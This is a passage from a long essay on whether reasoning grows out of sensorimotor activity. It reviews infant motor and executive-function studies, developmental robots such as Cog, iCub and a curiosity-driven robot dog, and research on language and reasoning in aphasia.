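### Skilled hands and self-control

Choosing an action based on what one knows also requires executive function, the ability to hold information in mind, resist impulses and switch between rules. The 2026 review *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* reports that researchers now often use the A-not-B task to measure it in infants. In *An Embodied Account of Early Executive-Function Development* (2016), Gottwald and colleagues proposed that executive function develops from the control of movement.

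*Good motor control boosts learning* (Bäckström, 2016) describes a study of 70 children aged 18 months at Uppsala University. The children put toys into a large box nearby and a small box farther away while cameras tracked their arms. The researchers measured the top speed of the first burst of movement, because a child who has planned a reach can do more of it in one fast movement and needs fewer corrections. In other tasks, the children had to leave a sparkly toy alone for up to 30 seconds (they waited seven seconds on average), find a toy in one of four drawers, and press a button to open a transparent lid instead of grabbing at the toy beneath it.

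Children who planned their reaches better were also better at waiting and at finding the right drawer. The abstract reports no such link for the transparent lid. The links it does report may be weak, because with 70 children a correlation of only 0.24 is statistically significant, and it would leave about 94 per cent of the variation in one skill unrelated to the other. Gottwald's thesis, *Infants in Control*, found that children start planning their movements earlier. At 14 months, they adjusted how they lifted an object to its weight, and how they reached to the difficulty of their next action.

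Later studies followed children over time. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Infant Motor Competence Predicts Executive Functions in Preschoolers*, tested 255 children in Beijing. Better motor skills at six and 12 months predicted better executive function at three years, but the children's general cognitive ability at two fully accounted for this relationship. Devine, Ribner and Hughes (2019), in *Measuring and Predicting Individual Differences in Executive Functions at 14 Months*, found that among 195 children, attention at four months predicted performance on two of four executive tasks at 14 months. Good attention may help a child learn both to reach and to wait sooner, even if reaching does not help her learn to wait.

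### What a correlation leaves open

Older children are better at nearly everything, so any two abilities will tend to go together in a group of mixed ages. Researchers can correct for this. If m is motor skill, e is executive function, a is age and r is the correlation between each pair, the correlation that remains when age is held constant is

(r_me − r_ma r_ea) / √((1 − r_ma²)(1 − r_ea²))

Rooney and Claxton (2026), in *The Relation Between Fine Motor Skills and Executive Function in Two-Year-Old Children*, had 33 children sort cards on a tablet by rules that changed. Sorting scores correlated 0.52 with skill at tasks such as copying shapes and threading beads, and 0.40 with skill at grasping. Controlling for age reduced these correlations to 0.43 and 0.30, and the correlation with grasping was no longer statistically significant in this small sample.

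This correction removes the effect of age but not of maturity, because children of the same age mature at different rates. If general maturity correlates 0.7 with both motor skill and executive function, and neither affects the other, the two will still correlate 0.49. If maturity also correlates 0.6 with age, holding age constant reduces this only to 0.38. A correlation close to Rooney and Claxton's larger one could therefore arise even if action had no influence on thought. They say that their design cannot settle the cause, and that shared brain mechanisms might explain the link.

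Repeated measurements give somewhat better evidence. Lyu, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Relationship Between Executive Function and Motor Skills in Early Childhood*, followed 2,164 children from age three to five and used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between children from changes within each child. When a child's hand skills were ahead of her own usual level one year, her executive function tended to be better than usual the next. Lasting differences such as genes or family background cannot easily explain this result, but a brain change that improves the hands first and self-control a year later could. The study also relied on parents' reports for both abilities, and a parent who becomes more impressed with a child may raise both ratings.

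### Children who can move very little

In 1973 Claire Kopp and Josephine Shaperman described a child born without arms or legs whose intellectual development was within the normal range at about three years. The case suggests that thought does not depend entirely on handling things and moving about, and that handling things may not be necessary.

Researchers can study larger groups of children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* reviews experiments on young children with the intermediate form, who had never crawled or walked. The researchers could compare these children's spatial abilities with those of other children. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* reports that clinicians often describe children with the disease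 as unusually alert and observant, but it presents two children with intellectual impairment. Studies done before effective treatment was available have conflicting results, partly because many tests for young children require them to move.

*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 treated toddlers with the severe form, aged 18 to 30 months. All scored at the bottom of the scale for large movements such as standing and walking. Their median cognitive score was 85, against 100 in the general population, and 18 of the 32 scored within the normal range. Cognitive scores did not correlate reliably with overall motor function, but they correlated 0.65 with hand skill. That correlation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for overall motor function.

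The result for the hands is what we would expect if handling objects contributes to thinking. But hand skill and cognition may also depend on some of the same brain circuits, and the disease may affect both. Some items in the cognitive test require a child to reach for or handle something, although the scoring ignores speed and neatness. Biagi and colleagues accept both kinds of explanation. The scores do show that many children's thinking develops normally even though they cannot stand or walk.

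All of these children could act in some way, if only by looking, and most could use their voices and hands a little. *Infants in Control—Evidence for Agency in 6- to 10-Months-Old Infants* (2025) used displays that responded to where infants looked, and found evidence that infants could control events with their eyes months before they plan arm movements well. A defender of Piaget can argue that controlled looking supplies the necessary experience. That is plausible, but it makes Piaget's claim harder to refute, since only an infant who could not control even her eyes would count against it.

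### Changing the experience

The clearest way to separate the explanations is to give some infants extra practice and compare them with others of the same age. In 1929 Arnold Gesell and Helen Thompson trained one of a pair of identical twins to climb stairs, starting at 46 weeks, and did not train the other until 53 weeks. After two weeks of practice, the second twin climbed about as well as the first, who had had six. For that skill, maturity mattered more than early practice. They did not test whether climbing improved anything else.

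Libertus, Joh and Needham (2015), in *Motor training at 3 months affects object exploration 12 months later*, tested for wider effects in 40 three-month-olds who were not yet reaching on their own. For two weeks, some infants practised with their parents' help, wearing mittens that toys stuck to, so that a swipe of the arm brought a toy along. Others had only passive experience, in which they did not make the contact happen themselves. A year later, the infants with active practice explored objects more and concentrated better than infants with passive experience or no training. Infants' grasping after the training, but not before it, predicted their later exploration.

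The researchers chose which training each infant received, so general maturity cannot easily explain the difference between the groups. The passive group also makes it unlikely that extra attention from parents was responsible. This is the best evidence here that early action affects later mental development. However, the groups were small, and exploring and concentrating are not reasoning. The training could also have led to the result indirectly, through a long chain of effects, since infants who hold more toys may get more conversation about them.

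The two explanations make different predictions about several other comparisons.

| Comparison | If action builds thought | If both mature together |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice at one action | Gains in reasoning about what that action affects | Gains in the action alone |
| Infants born early, compared at the same age since conception | Those born earlier are ahead, because they have had more practice | No difference, apart from harm due to early birth |
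| Infants who cannot perform one kind of action | Delays mainly in what that action would have taught them | Delays only where the condition affects the brain |
| Infants whose practice starts late | Thought starts late too | Thought arrives at the usual time |

A more exact experiment, based on the dynamic field model, could test whether practice at reaching raises the resting level h. If it does, infants who train actively at three months should later tolerate longer delays in the A-not-B task than infants with passive experience. If h rises only because the brain grows, training might make infants' reaches quicker and more accurate, but it should not change the delay at which they start to search in the wrong place.

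## The developmental robotics programmes and their results

Researchers can control a robot's upbringing in ways they cannot control an infant's. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine with a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s and called their field developmental robotics. They build robots that gain abilities in stages through experience, as children do. According to Lungarella and Gómez's (2009) entry on the field in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, its supporters expected that long interaction with the world would give a robot experience and common sense, which "then supports more complex reasoning". If that is right, the robots should show some sign of such reasoning.

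### Cog

In 1993 Brooks's group at MIT began work on Cog, a humanoid robot built from the waist up. It had cameras for eyes, microphones for ears and 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving its joints. MIT News' *Can a robot teach us how people learn?* described the project as a serious attempt at "something approaching general purpose cognitive abilities". Brooks said more bluntly in Times Higher Education's *He saw that it was good*, "We're building a human being." Cog was the robot he pointed to in his 1997 answer to Kirsh.

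Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998), in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, set out four principles that they drew from research on people:

- Development: the robot acquires its skills in an order that makes each one easier to learn.
- Social interaction: people teach the robot and simplify its tasks, a kind of help that psychologists call scaffolding.
- Embodiment: the body does part of the work. Someone putting a jug of milk into a refrigerator lets the arm swing like a pendulum and only corrects the swing.
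- Integration: the robot combines its senses and uses one to train another. Things that make a noise often move, so Cog learned to locate sounds by watching for movement.

The best example of the first principle is an experiment from 1996, in which Matthew Marjanović, Brian Scassellati and Matthew Williamson had Cog learn to point at things it saw. It worked as follows:

1. Cog learned an eye-movement map, which converts a position in the camera image into the eye movement that brings that position to the centre.
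2. Cog looked at a target and turned its head to face it. A second map, still untrained, converted the direction of its gaze into a position for the arm, by blending a few ready-made postures.
3. Cog watched its arm move and found the hand in the image. The eye-movement map then gave the eye movement it would need to look at the hand instead of the target.
4. That eye movement measured how far the arm had missed, and Cog used it to correct the second map.

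If the hand ends up 60 pixels to the right of the target, and the eye-movement map gives a turn of 12 degrees for that distance, the arm has pointed 12 degrees too far to the right. Cog can therefore use its older skill to correct its reach, without being told the right answer. Adams, Breazeal and colleagues report in *Humanoid Robots* that Cog could reach effectively for a target after a few hours of this practice. Learning in two steps also made the problem smaller, because a single map would have had to convert a two-dimensional position directly into settings for nine joints.

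This is evidence that a later skill can grow out of a simpler one, since without the eye-movement map Cog would have had no error signal for its arm. But the experimenters had arranged the reuse in advance, and pointing at something in plain view is still adaptive behaviour. The skill also did not extend beyond the space in which Cog had practised, because its method could only blend the ready-made postures.

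Cog's other achievements were similar. It could turn a crank, saw wood, play with a Slinky, drum along with a person, find faces and copy a nod. Simulated nerve cells at each joint adjusted to the swing of the arm, so Cog could crank and saw without a model of its arm or the tool.

The original plan for Cog went much further, with layers for recognising objects of any kind and for an early form of language, and one layer named after a theory of consciousness. Around 2000, Adams and colleagues still described their work on understanding other minds as preliminary. Cog could detect faces and eyes, and they were working on eye contact. Neither account of the project reports that Cog ever searched for a hidden object, made a plan or compared two options. Brooks remarked in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that the robot seemed eerily human to people although there was very little content inside it.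 Herbert, the can-collecting robot, had misled onlookers in much the same way. Spinney reports in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* that by 2005 Brooks's goals were a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's ability to recognise objects.

### Stages that the designers chose

In an early criticism, *Can Development Be Designed?*, Rutkowska (1995) objected that Cog's builders had chosen its stages of development. For reaching, they planned successive layers for keeping the body stable, bringing the hands together, watching its own hand and batting at objects. Cog would gain each new ability when someone added a layer. Rutkowska wanted to know what the existing layers could develop into as they ran in the world.

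Copying the order of infant behaviour also requires knowing what each behaviour is, and psychologists often don't. Infants who already bat at objects go through a period of raising an arm towards things, often with visible effort, before they reach properly. The plan for Cog left out this stage. It included bringing the hands to the middle of the body, but there is no agreement on why infants do that.

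Rutkowska's own observations show how easily a designer could mistake the cause of a behaviour. She had infants watch an object pass behind a screen. Three-month-olds and nine-month-olds sometimes looked at the far side before the object came out. The younger infants got there because they kept moving their eyes, while the older ones paused when the object vanished and then looked straight across. Six-month-olds looked there early less often than either group and often turned back to where the object had disappeared. A designer who gave a robot modelled on three-month-olds a layer for "expecting hidden objects" would have reproduced the early look to the far side without the continued eye movement that caused it.

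### The workshops, Babybot and iCub

The epigenetic robotics workshops, which began in 2001, brought together engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) explain in *Developmental robotics* that the engineers hoped studies of children would help them build more adaptable robots, while the psychologists and neuroscientists wanted to test theories of development by implementing them in robots.

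In *Sensorimotor Interaction in a Developing Robot*, a paper for the first workshop, Metta, Sandini and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a learner should begin simple and become more complex as it gains experience. A learner with many adjustable parts and few examples will fit those examples closely and do badly on new ones. On this view, a newborn's blurred sight and limited control of its limbs are an advantage.

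The robot Babybot had a head, a torso and one arm, with 12 degrees of freedom in all. If each could take ten positions, there would be 10¹² combinations, and trying one per second would take more than 30,000 years. Learning two joints at a time would leave only 600 combinations, which would take ten minutes to try. This depends on being able to learn the parts separately, which Babybot could do because fixed reflexes controlled the joints it was not yet learning to control. It learned to move its eyes, then to keep its gaze steady, then to move its head, and then to convert the direction of its gaze into a reach, much as Cog had done.

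The same Italian laboratory helped to lead the European Commission-funded project that built iCub, a humanoid robot 94 centimetres tall, about the size of a three-year-old. In *The iCub Cognitive Architecture*, Vernon, Metta and Sandini argue that a robot cannot skip development, because its understanding of the world consists of what it has experienced, and that it needs a humanlike body to understand the world in a way compatible with ours. They therefore gave iCub 53 degrees of freedom, mostly in its head, arms and hands, and designed it to crawl and sit up.

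Vernon and colleagues used studies of infants to decide which abilities the iCub robot should start with. These included turning the eyes towards striking events, looking at faces, moving the hands towards the middle of the view, noticing when someone looks back, and telling small numbers of things apart. The robot was then to learn to follow objects that pass behind others, to reach, and to copy demonstrations. After that it would play, putting things into holes and stacking blocks, first blocks of the same size and shape and finally blocks that differed in both.

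The design also allowed for a kind of reasoning. Two linked memories would let iCub rehearse actions faster than it could perform them, much as Hesslow proposed for the brain. Vernon and colleagues included two components to disturb this loop so that it would produce alternatives, but said these components were not yet specified.

That paper describes a plan, so it is not evidence of what iCub later did. Even the plan required little reasoning, since a child can learn to stack blocks by trial and error with all of them in view. If the rehearsal loop had worked, it would have been because people designed it. The project's clearest success was supplying a tool. In 2025, Brooks credited it with making possible many tens of humanoid robots in laboratories around the world.

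### A robot that looks for progress

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Playground Experiment* that hand-made stages also require a designer to invent easier versions of every task, and a reward for each. That might work for one or two tasks, but not for the thousands a child learns. Infants also choose what to play with, and often prefer keys and magazines to the toys adults pick for them. Oudeyer and Kaplan, at Sony's laboratory in Paris, therefore built a robot that rewarded itself for learning.

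Earlier curious robots had sought out whatever they predicted worst. Such a robot can get stuck in front of a television that shows only "snow", because nothing is harder to predict. Rewarding any drop in error from one moment to the next doesn't help either. The robot could open its eyes to the snow and then shut them, and its error would fall every time it shut them. Oudeyer and colleagues' program avoids both traps by comparing like with like:

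1. Before acting, the robot predicts what its sensors will report. Afterwards it records the squared error, E = (predicted − actual)².
2. It sorts its experiences into regions of similar situations and actions. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors.
3. When a region has collected enough examples (50 in the first version), the program splits it in two, so that the outcomes within each half are as alike as possible.
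4. For each region it calculates learning progress, the fall in the average error:

LP(t) = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t)

5. Given several possible actions, the robot usually takes the one whose region has made the most progress lately. About one time in five it acts at random.

Here Ē(t) is the average of the region's latest errors, and Ē(t − τ) is the same average τ tries earlier. Since t counts only the tries in that region, the robot compares its performance with its eyes shut to its earlier performance with them shut.

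Suppose a robot can watch television static, turn its head towards a toy, or bat the toy. The static is random, head turning is easy, and batting is difficult but learnable.

| Activity | Average error, early on | Progress | Average error, later | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the snow | 0.70, then 0.70 | 0 | 0.70, then 0.70 | 0 |
| Turning the head | 0.40, then 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02, then 0.02 | 0 |
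| Batting the toy | 0.60, then 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50, then 0.35 | 0.15 |

The robot that looks for progress turns its head until it has mastered that, then starts batting. Without its random actions, it would have too little experience of batting to notice any progress. A robot that looked for large errors would watch the snow in both periods, and one that preferred small errors would keep turning its head forever.

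Noise can still distort the method's estimates of progress. If errors on the snow have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the robot compares averages of 26 errors taken 15 tries apart, the snow will often seem to show progress of about 0.06 by chance. That is as much progress as the robot really makes at first with batting. The robot will therefore watch the television now and then, but the apparent progress disappears as it watches more.

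The group tested this first on a simulated two-wheeled robot and a toy that responded to sounds. One range of sounds made the toy move at random (noise), one made it jump to the robot (an easy task), and one made it stop, so that its distance depended on how the robot moved (a harder but learnable task). After about 250 actions the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it. Once it could predict the result, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, and it rarely produced the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 repetitions it learned the harder task about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

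### What happened on the play mat

In the playground experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a leg, but it could not walk. Three on/off sensors registered whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or faced something that was swinging. It had no information about how its movements and sensors were connected. To find out that bashing makes a toy swing, for example, it had to look at the toy while bashing it.

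In a typical run the robot first acted at random, then mostly looked around, then tried biting in every direction, and then bashing in every direction. After that it kept looking near one of the toys, learned to bite the toy that it could bite, and finally learned to bash the other. Nobody had programmed this sequence or rewarded any of the steps.

Each run took most of a day, so the group trained a program on several thousand of the robot's actions and used it to simulate the mat. In all 200 simulated runs, the robot reached a period of repeated successful biting, and in 78 per cent it reached a period of successful bashing. In 34 per cent it followed the whole typical order, in which looking came first and aimless biting and bashing came before the aimed versions. *What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (2015) compares these results with the development of children, many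 of whom pass through similar stages while some take quite different paths.

This answers Rutkowska's complaint, since the stages came from the robot's learning and its surroundings. It is weaker evidence that later abilities grew out of earlier ones. The later skills could have come later only because they were harder. Looking requires the robot to set two numbers, biting three and bashing four, and it took them up in that order. Each region also has its own predictor, so what the robot learns about looking in one region does not improve its predictions about bashing in another.

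The experiment could not have produced planning either. The group let everything on the mat come to rest after each action, so that nothing the robot did could affect its next opportunity. They also had the robot maximise only the progress it expected from its next action. They made both choices to keep the learning quick and the results easy to interpret. In their full 2007 account, they named the emergence of goals as one of the hardest open problems for this approach, and acknowledged that no system without explicit goals could be as flexible as one that had them.

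### Choosing goals, and simulated infants

*Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) describes a simulated agent with two networks, a world model and a second network that predicts the world model's errors. The agent chooses actions that it expects the world model to predict badly. It first learned how its own movement changes what it sees, then began to pay attention to objects, approach them and interact with them, without a built-in concept of an object. Because it seeks prediction errors rather than improvement in its predictions, it would be at risk of getting stuck watching unpredictable noise, such as television static.

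Oudeyer's group and others also built agents, which they call autotelic, that choose their own goals. These agents practise bringing about outcomes, while the robot dog only practised predicting them. In 2025 his group presented MAGELLAN, a language-model agent that estimates how fast it is improving at each of a great many goals and uses the estimates to decide what to practise. This brings learning progress closer to reasoned behaviour, because a goal represents an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But MAGELLAN's goals are sentences, and its language model had learned from text that people wrote.

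Researchers can also work in simulation, without a robot. MIMo, a simulated infant with the body of an 18-month-old, has two eyes, a sense of balance and touch sensors over its skin. In 2025 the BabyBench competition asked entrants to have MIMo discover its own body without external reward, by learning to touch itself and watch its own hands. Human infants do both within a few months of birth, so the field's current benchmarks are still far from testing reasoning.

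### Robots trained on human data

Most robot builders, meanwhile, skip any childlike period of development and train their robots on human demonstrations. Brooks describes this approach in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), with help from his colleague Benjie Holson. A person steers a robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, such as folding a towel, and repeats it hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla planned to go further and train their robots on videos of people using their hands.

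This works for some tasks that earlier methods could not do. A towel, for example, can crumple in too many ways for anyone to write rules for them all. Holson also lists what the recordings leave out. The robot gets no information about forces at its wrists, has little control of individual fingers and no useful sense of touch, and places things only to within one to three centimetres. Folding a towel doesn't require force sensing, touch or finer control, but cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand does.

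Brooks concludes that humanoids trained like this will not become dexterous, and he calls the hope that they will soon replace people at manual work "pure fantasy thinking". In a January 2026 update, quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), he remained sure, for the next ten years at least, that companies were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He was less sure of his further argument that learning itself might be the wrong approach. Brooks has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because he runs a company that sells wheeled robots, and he mentions investors who asked why anyone would buy those when humanoids were coming.

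His forecast may also prove too pessimistic. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a model, π0.5, that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It had learned from recordings of many robots and from images and text on the web. It first produces a short description of the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements to carry it out. Using words to break a job into steps is much closer to reasoned behaviour than anything Cog did.

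Such robots bear on one of the claims that Gershenson conflated, that anyone building higher abilities must start from adaptive behaviour. Vernon and colleagues argued for a strong version of it, that nobody could skip a robot's development. π0.5 never crawled, batted at toys or explored out of curiosity, yet it acquired skills that no robot trained in developmental stages has shown. However, it learned from recordings and web text that came from adults who had developed in the usual way. It therefore provides little evidence about whether reasoning can grow from adaptive behaviour when there is nobody to copy.

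### Why reasoning did not follow

Robots are slow, which is the most obvious explanation for the modest record but cannot be the whole one. The robot dog performed about one action per second, or at most 86,400 in a full day. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent took 250 million steps, about 3,000 times as many, before they looked for plans inside it. Robots also break, and their builders have to spend much of their time on motors and cameras. Simulations avoid these problems and have been easy to run for years, yet simulated infants are still at the stage of discovering their hands.

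Cog and iCub can fairly be criticised for their hand-designed stages. When designers decide the order of the skills and what each part will be reused for, the robot has few opportunities to develop anything they did not foresee. Curiosity removes that restriction, and the robot dog did organise its own sequence of skills, but it did not get beyond biting and bashing.

The tasks explain more. Almost everything these robots did was situation-determined, in Kirsh's terms, because the target was in view and mistakes did no harm. On the play mat, a mistake could not affect the next try. By contrast, the Sokoban agent and Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey faced tasks that rewarded looking ahead. A robot that never meets such a task has no reason to plan, however long it spends developing.

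The designers' theories probably made this worse. Brooks and colleagues wanted to show that people rely less on inner models than traditional artificial intelligence had assumed. They cited an experiment in which people copying a pattern of coloured blocks noticed only the most drastic changes made while they looked away. People apparently looked back at the pattern instead of remembering it. The experiment is good evidence about how people copy something that remains in view, but not about how they handle representation-hungry tasks. A group that regarded inner models as a mistake was unlikely to give its robot problems that required them.

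It is also possible that the premise is wrong, and that no amount of sensing and acting leads to reasoning without some further ingredient. Lungarella and Gómez acknowledge that by 2009 no theory of developing systems had emerged to explain what would have to be in place. They point out that an organism cannot develop if none or all of its abilities are built in, and they list the choice of starting abilities among the field's unsolved problems. Until that problem is solved, a robot's failure is weak evidence against the premise, because its builders can always say they gave it the wrong starting abilities.

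Brooks measures the results differently in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), where he counts behaviour-based robotics among the four main approaches to artificial intelligence. He credits it with more than 20 million robots in people's homes and a control method used in most video games, and concludes that it has "at least been a commercial success". Those robots clean floors, a job in which the next move rarely depends on anything beyond the range of their sensors.

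A direct test of the premise would need a playground in which objects stay where the robot leaves them. A toy pushed under a shelf would remain there, a box could block the only way to it, and progress on one skill would sometimes require setting up another several steps ahead. If curious robots learned to push, fetch and open things there over hundreds of millions of actions, yet never looked ahead, that would be strong evidence against the founders' expectation. The experiments so far have been too short, and their environments too forgiving of mistakes, to provide that evidence.

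## Language, other people and reasoning learned from text

Oudeyer's robot dog learned on its mat with nobody to talk to, whereas a child grows up among people who talk to her. Gershenson thought that higher cognition can develop only in a society, because complex manipulation of concepts requires a language and an individual can develop a language only in a society. If he is right, a curious robot playing alone would never reach reasoned behaviour, however well designed its playground was.

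### Speech turned inward

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic account of how talk between people could become thought. He held that a child's higher abilities appear first between her and other people, and only later within her. For speech, the change has three steps:

1. Adults direct the child with words, and she learns to direct others in the same way.
2. From about the age of three, she also talks aloud to herself while she works.
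3. This talk becomes shorter and then silent, and she can use it to plan.

Piaget regarded young children's talk to themselves as a sign that they could not yet take a listener's point of view, and he expected it to die out. Vygotsky argued in *Thought and Language* (1934) that it becomes silent inner speech. When he made tasks harder, for example by leaving out a coloured pencil that a child needed, this talk's share of the children's speech almost doubled. One child of five and a half was drawing a tram when the pencil broke. The child muttered "It's broken", took up paints and drew a tram damaged in an accident. The remark seems to have set the plan for the picture. But children may also talk to themselves more when frustrated, so the increase alone does not prove that the talk helps them.

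Vygotsky's account requires few new mechanisms. A child who can already respond to other people's words says words herself and responds to those. This resembles Hesslow's simulation, in which a brain responds to sensations it has produced itself. A sentence can also represent "next Thursday", which a forward model of the body does not.

### Words as stand-ins

Andy Clark helped to formulate the challenge from representation-hungry problems, but in *Beyond the Flesh* (2005) he finds it less compelling than he once did. A thinker can often use something present to stand in for what is absent. An architect planning a building that does not yet exist usually has a drawing or a cardboard model. She can look at it, point to parts of it and move them about, using the same skills she uses on other things in front of her. She can also take her time, whereas a tennis player has to return a serve when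 it arrives. Clark calls the drawing a surrogate situation, and he regards words as the most powerful surrogates.

His best evidence comes from chimpanzees. Experimenters taught some of them to use one plastic tag for pairs of identical objects and another for pairs of different objects. These chimpanzees could then learn the harder task of judging whether two pairs showed the same relation. For example, two cups and two shoes show the same relation because the objects within each pair match. Chimpanzees without tag training failed. The experimenters suggest that a trained chimpanzee recalls the tag for identical objects when it sees the cups and again when it sees the shoes. It then only has to see that the two tags match, and it could already match objects.

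In another experiment, a chimpanzee had to point to one of two bowls of fruit, knowing that the bowl it pointed to would go to another animal. To get more fruit, it had to point to the smaller amount, but it could not stop itself from pointing to the larger. It succeeded when numerals it had learned replaced the fruit. A numeral represents a quantity but is not food, so it did not trigger the usual reaction.

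Clark also discusses an experiment on people who had lost their sense of direction in a rectangular room. A toy is hidden in one corner, and the opposite corner has the same shape, so only something like a coloured wall distinguishes the two. Rats and infants who cannot yet talk search both corners equally often. Adults combine the shape and the colour, but they failed to do so while repeating speech heard through headphones. Tapping out a rhythm, which taxes memory at least as much, did not have this effect. The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes such results to mean that sentences join information from separate parts of the mind, a job for which Papineau proposed an extra module. Clark thinks that words merely direct attention to the right combination of features.

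On either reading, words help extend the range of adaptive skills. But people invented the tags and numerals and trained the chimpanzees to use them, so these experiments do not explain how a group could acquire symbols without a teacher.

### Language games

Luc Steels, who led research laboratories in Brussels and Paris, tried to have robots develop symbols among themselves. Steels, in *Intelligence with Representation*, compares a word to a path across a lawn. People who take a short cut wear away the grass, which makes the route plainer to the next person, until everyone uses it. His agents played what he called language games, most famously in the Talking Heads experiment, where they looked at scenes through movable cameras. They began without words or categories. A game went roughly as follows:

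1. The program loaded two agents from a population of up to thousands into robot bodies that faced the same scene. One became the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker chose an object and looked for a category that distinguished it from the others. If it had none, it made one, for example by dividing the range of a sensor in two.
3. The speaker uttered the word that had worked best for that category in earlier games, or invented one.
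4. The hearer guessed which object the speaker meant. If the guess was right, both agents raised their scores for the word.
5. If it was wrong, the hearer tried to work out the speaker's meaning, with help from a gesture, and the agents adjusted their words or categories.

A simplified calculation shows why the scores matter. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents call an object "wabo" and 40 call it "dimi". If every hearer switched as soon as it met the other word, about 24 of the 40 would switch to "wabo" in one round and 24 of the 60 would switch to "dimi", so neither word would gain. Now suppose that an agent's record of past success makes it switch only after meeting the other word twice in a row. About 14 agents (40 × 0.6²) would switch to "wabo" and 10 (60 × 0.4²) to "dimi". The majority would grow to about 65, then 72, then 80. A small lead that arose by chance becomes a convention, although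 no agent knows which word the majority uses.

Steels's populations did settle in this way, with one word for a meaning gradually displacing the others. Each agent built its own categories, and agents that never talked to one another usually ended up with different sets. Categories that led to misunderstandings did not last, so agents that talked to one another came to share them. The meanings of words later changed as new agents joined.

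Steels showed that a group can create a shared vocabulary without a teacher or a central plan. He supplied the rules of the game, including taking turns and keeping scores, so the experiments do not explain why animals would start to play. The agents also talked about objects in front of them. Steels expected that representations used between agents could later become inner ones, much as Vygotsky had proposed, but he acknowledged that his group had not yet shown agents using their words to plan, think or remember.

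### People who reason without language

Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes, find their way and work out what someone else believes. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews these findings, which are evidence against the view that thinking is speech turned inward. Brain scans of healthy adults also provide evidence against it. A set of areas on the left side of the brain responds to sentences whether people hear, read or sign them, but responds very little when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code.

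Formal logic had been studied less, although it seems the kind of thought most likely to depend on sentences. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned healthy adults and tested two people with severe aphasia, who scored no better than chance on sentence comprehension. In one task, participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to find the rule. If 5 7 becomes 7 5 7, the rule might be to copy the last number to the front, or to write the list backwards and then forwards, using the first number only once. A longer list shows which rule applies, because 8 6 3 becomes 3 8 6 3 under the first rule and 3 6 8 6 3 under the second.

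Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, reports that the two people with aphasia found the rule in 76 and 98 per cent of the problems, similar to the scores of 40 adults without brain damage. They also solved 25 and 26 of 30 puzzles about geometric patterns. Michalowski, in *Separating logic and language*, adds that they could convey the rules by gesture or with a sketch. The language areas of the healthy adults' brains hardly responded to any of the reasoning tasks.

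Other patients do worse. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) gave patients a card-sorting task in which they had to find the rule by trial and error, and the rule changed without warning. About 70 per cent of the patients worked out at least two of the six rules, but none of those with severe language impairment did. Patients who had trouble mainly with grammar often did well, so Baldo and colleagues accept that reasoning does not depend on grammar, but they doubt that it is independent of the meanings of words.

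Large strokes often damage neighbouring areas that serve reasoning, which could produce the association that Baldo and colleagues found. People who reason well with very little language are harder to explain away. Two people are a small sample, but a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the claim that reasoning always requires language. Fedorenko and colleagues also say that the cases they reviewed include people who had lost both grammar and word meanings.

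### Having learned to reason and learning to reason

These patients had all used language for decades before their injuries. Language could have helped them acquire their concepts as children and then become unnecessary. Kean and colleagues state that their results do not bear on how children learn to reason.

Deaf children whose parents do not sign may spend years with little access to any language, so they provide some evidence of what language contributes to reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build chains of causes, although some of these abilities develop late. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, stress these children's difficulties with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Adults with aphasia can usually still understand what others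 believe, which is what we would expect if language helps people develop this ability but is not needed to use it afterwards. Children without language also miss much of what other people could have told them, so it is unclear whether their delays come from a lack of words to think with or a lack of information.

The clearest evidence that some concepts depend on words comes from numbers. Deaf adults who have never learned number words have trouble representing exact quantities, even if they live among people who count and use money. Gershenson's claim is therefore too strong. Adults can reason without language, and children can learn some reasoning without it, but children will probably acquire certain concepts late or never unless other people give them a word or symbol for those concepts.

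### Reasoners without a childhood

Language models bear on another of the four claims that Gershenson conflated, the claim that anyone who builds reasoning must start from adaptive behaviour. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually from an enormous amount of writing, and then receives further training to answer questions and solve problems. It learns to reason without first having to find food or avoid walls.

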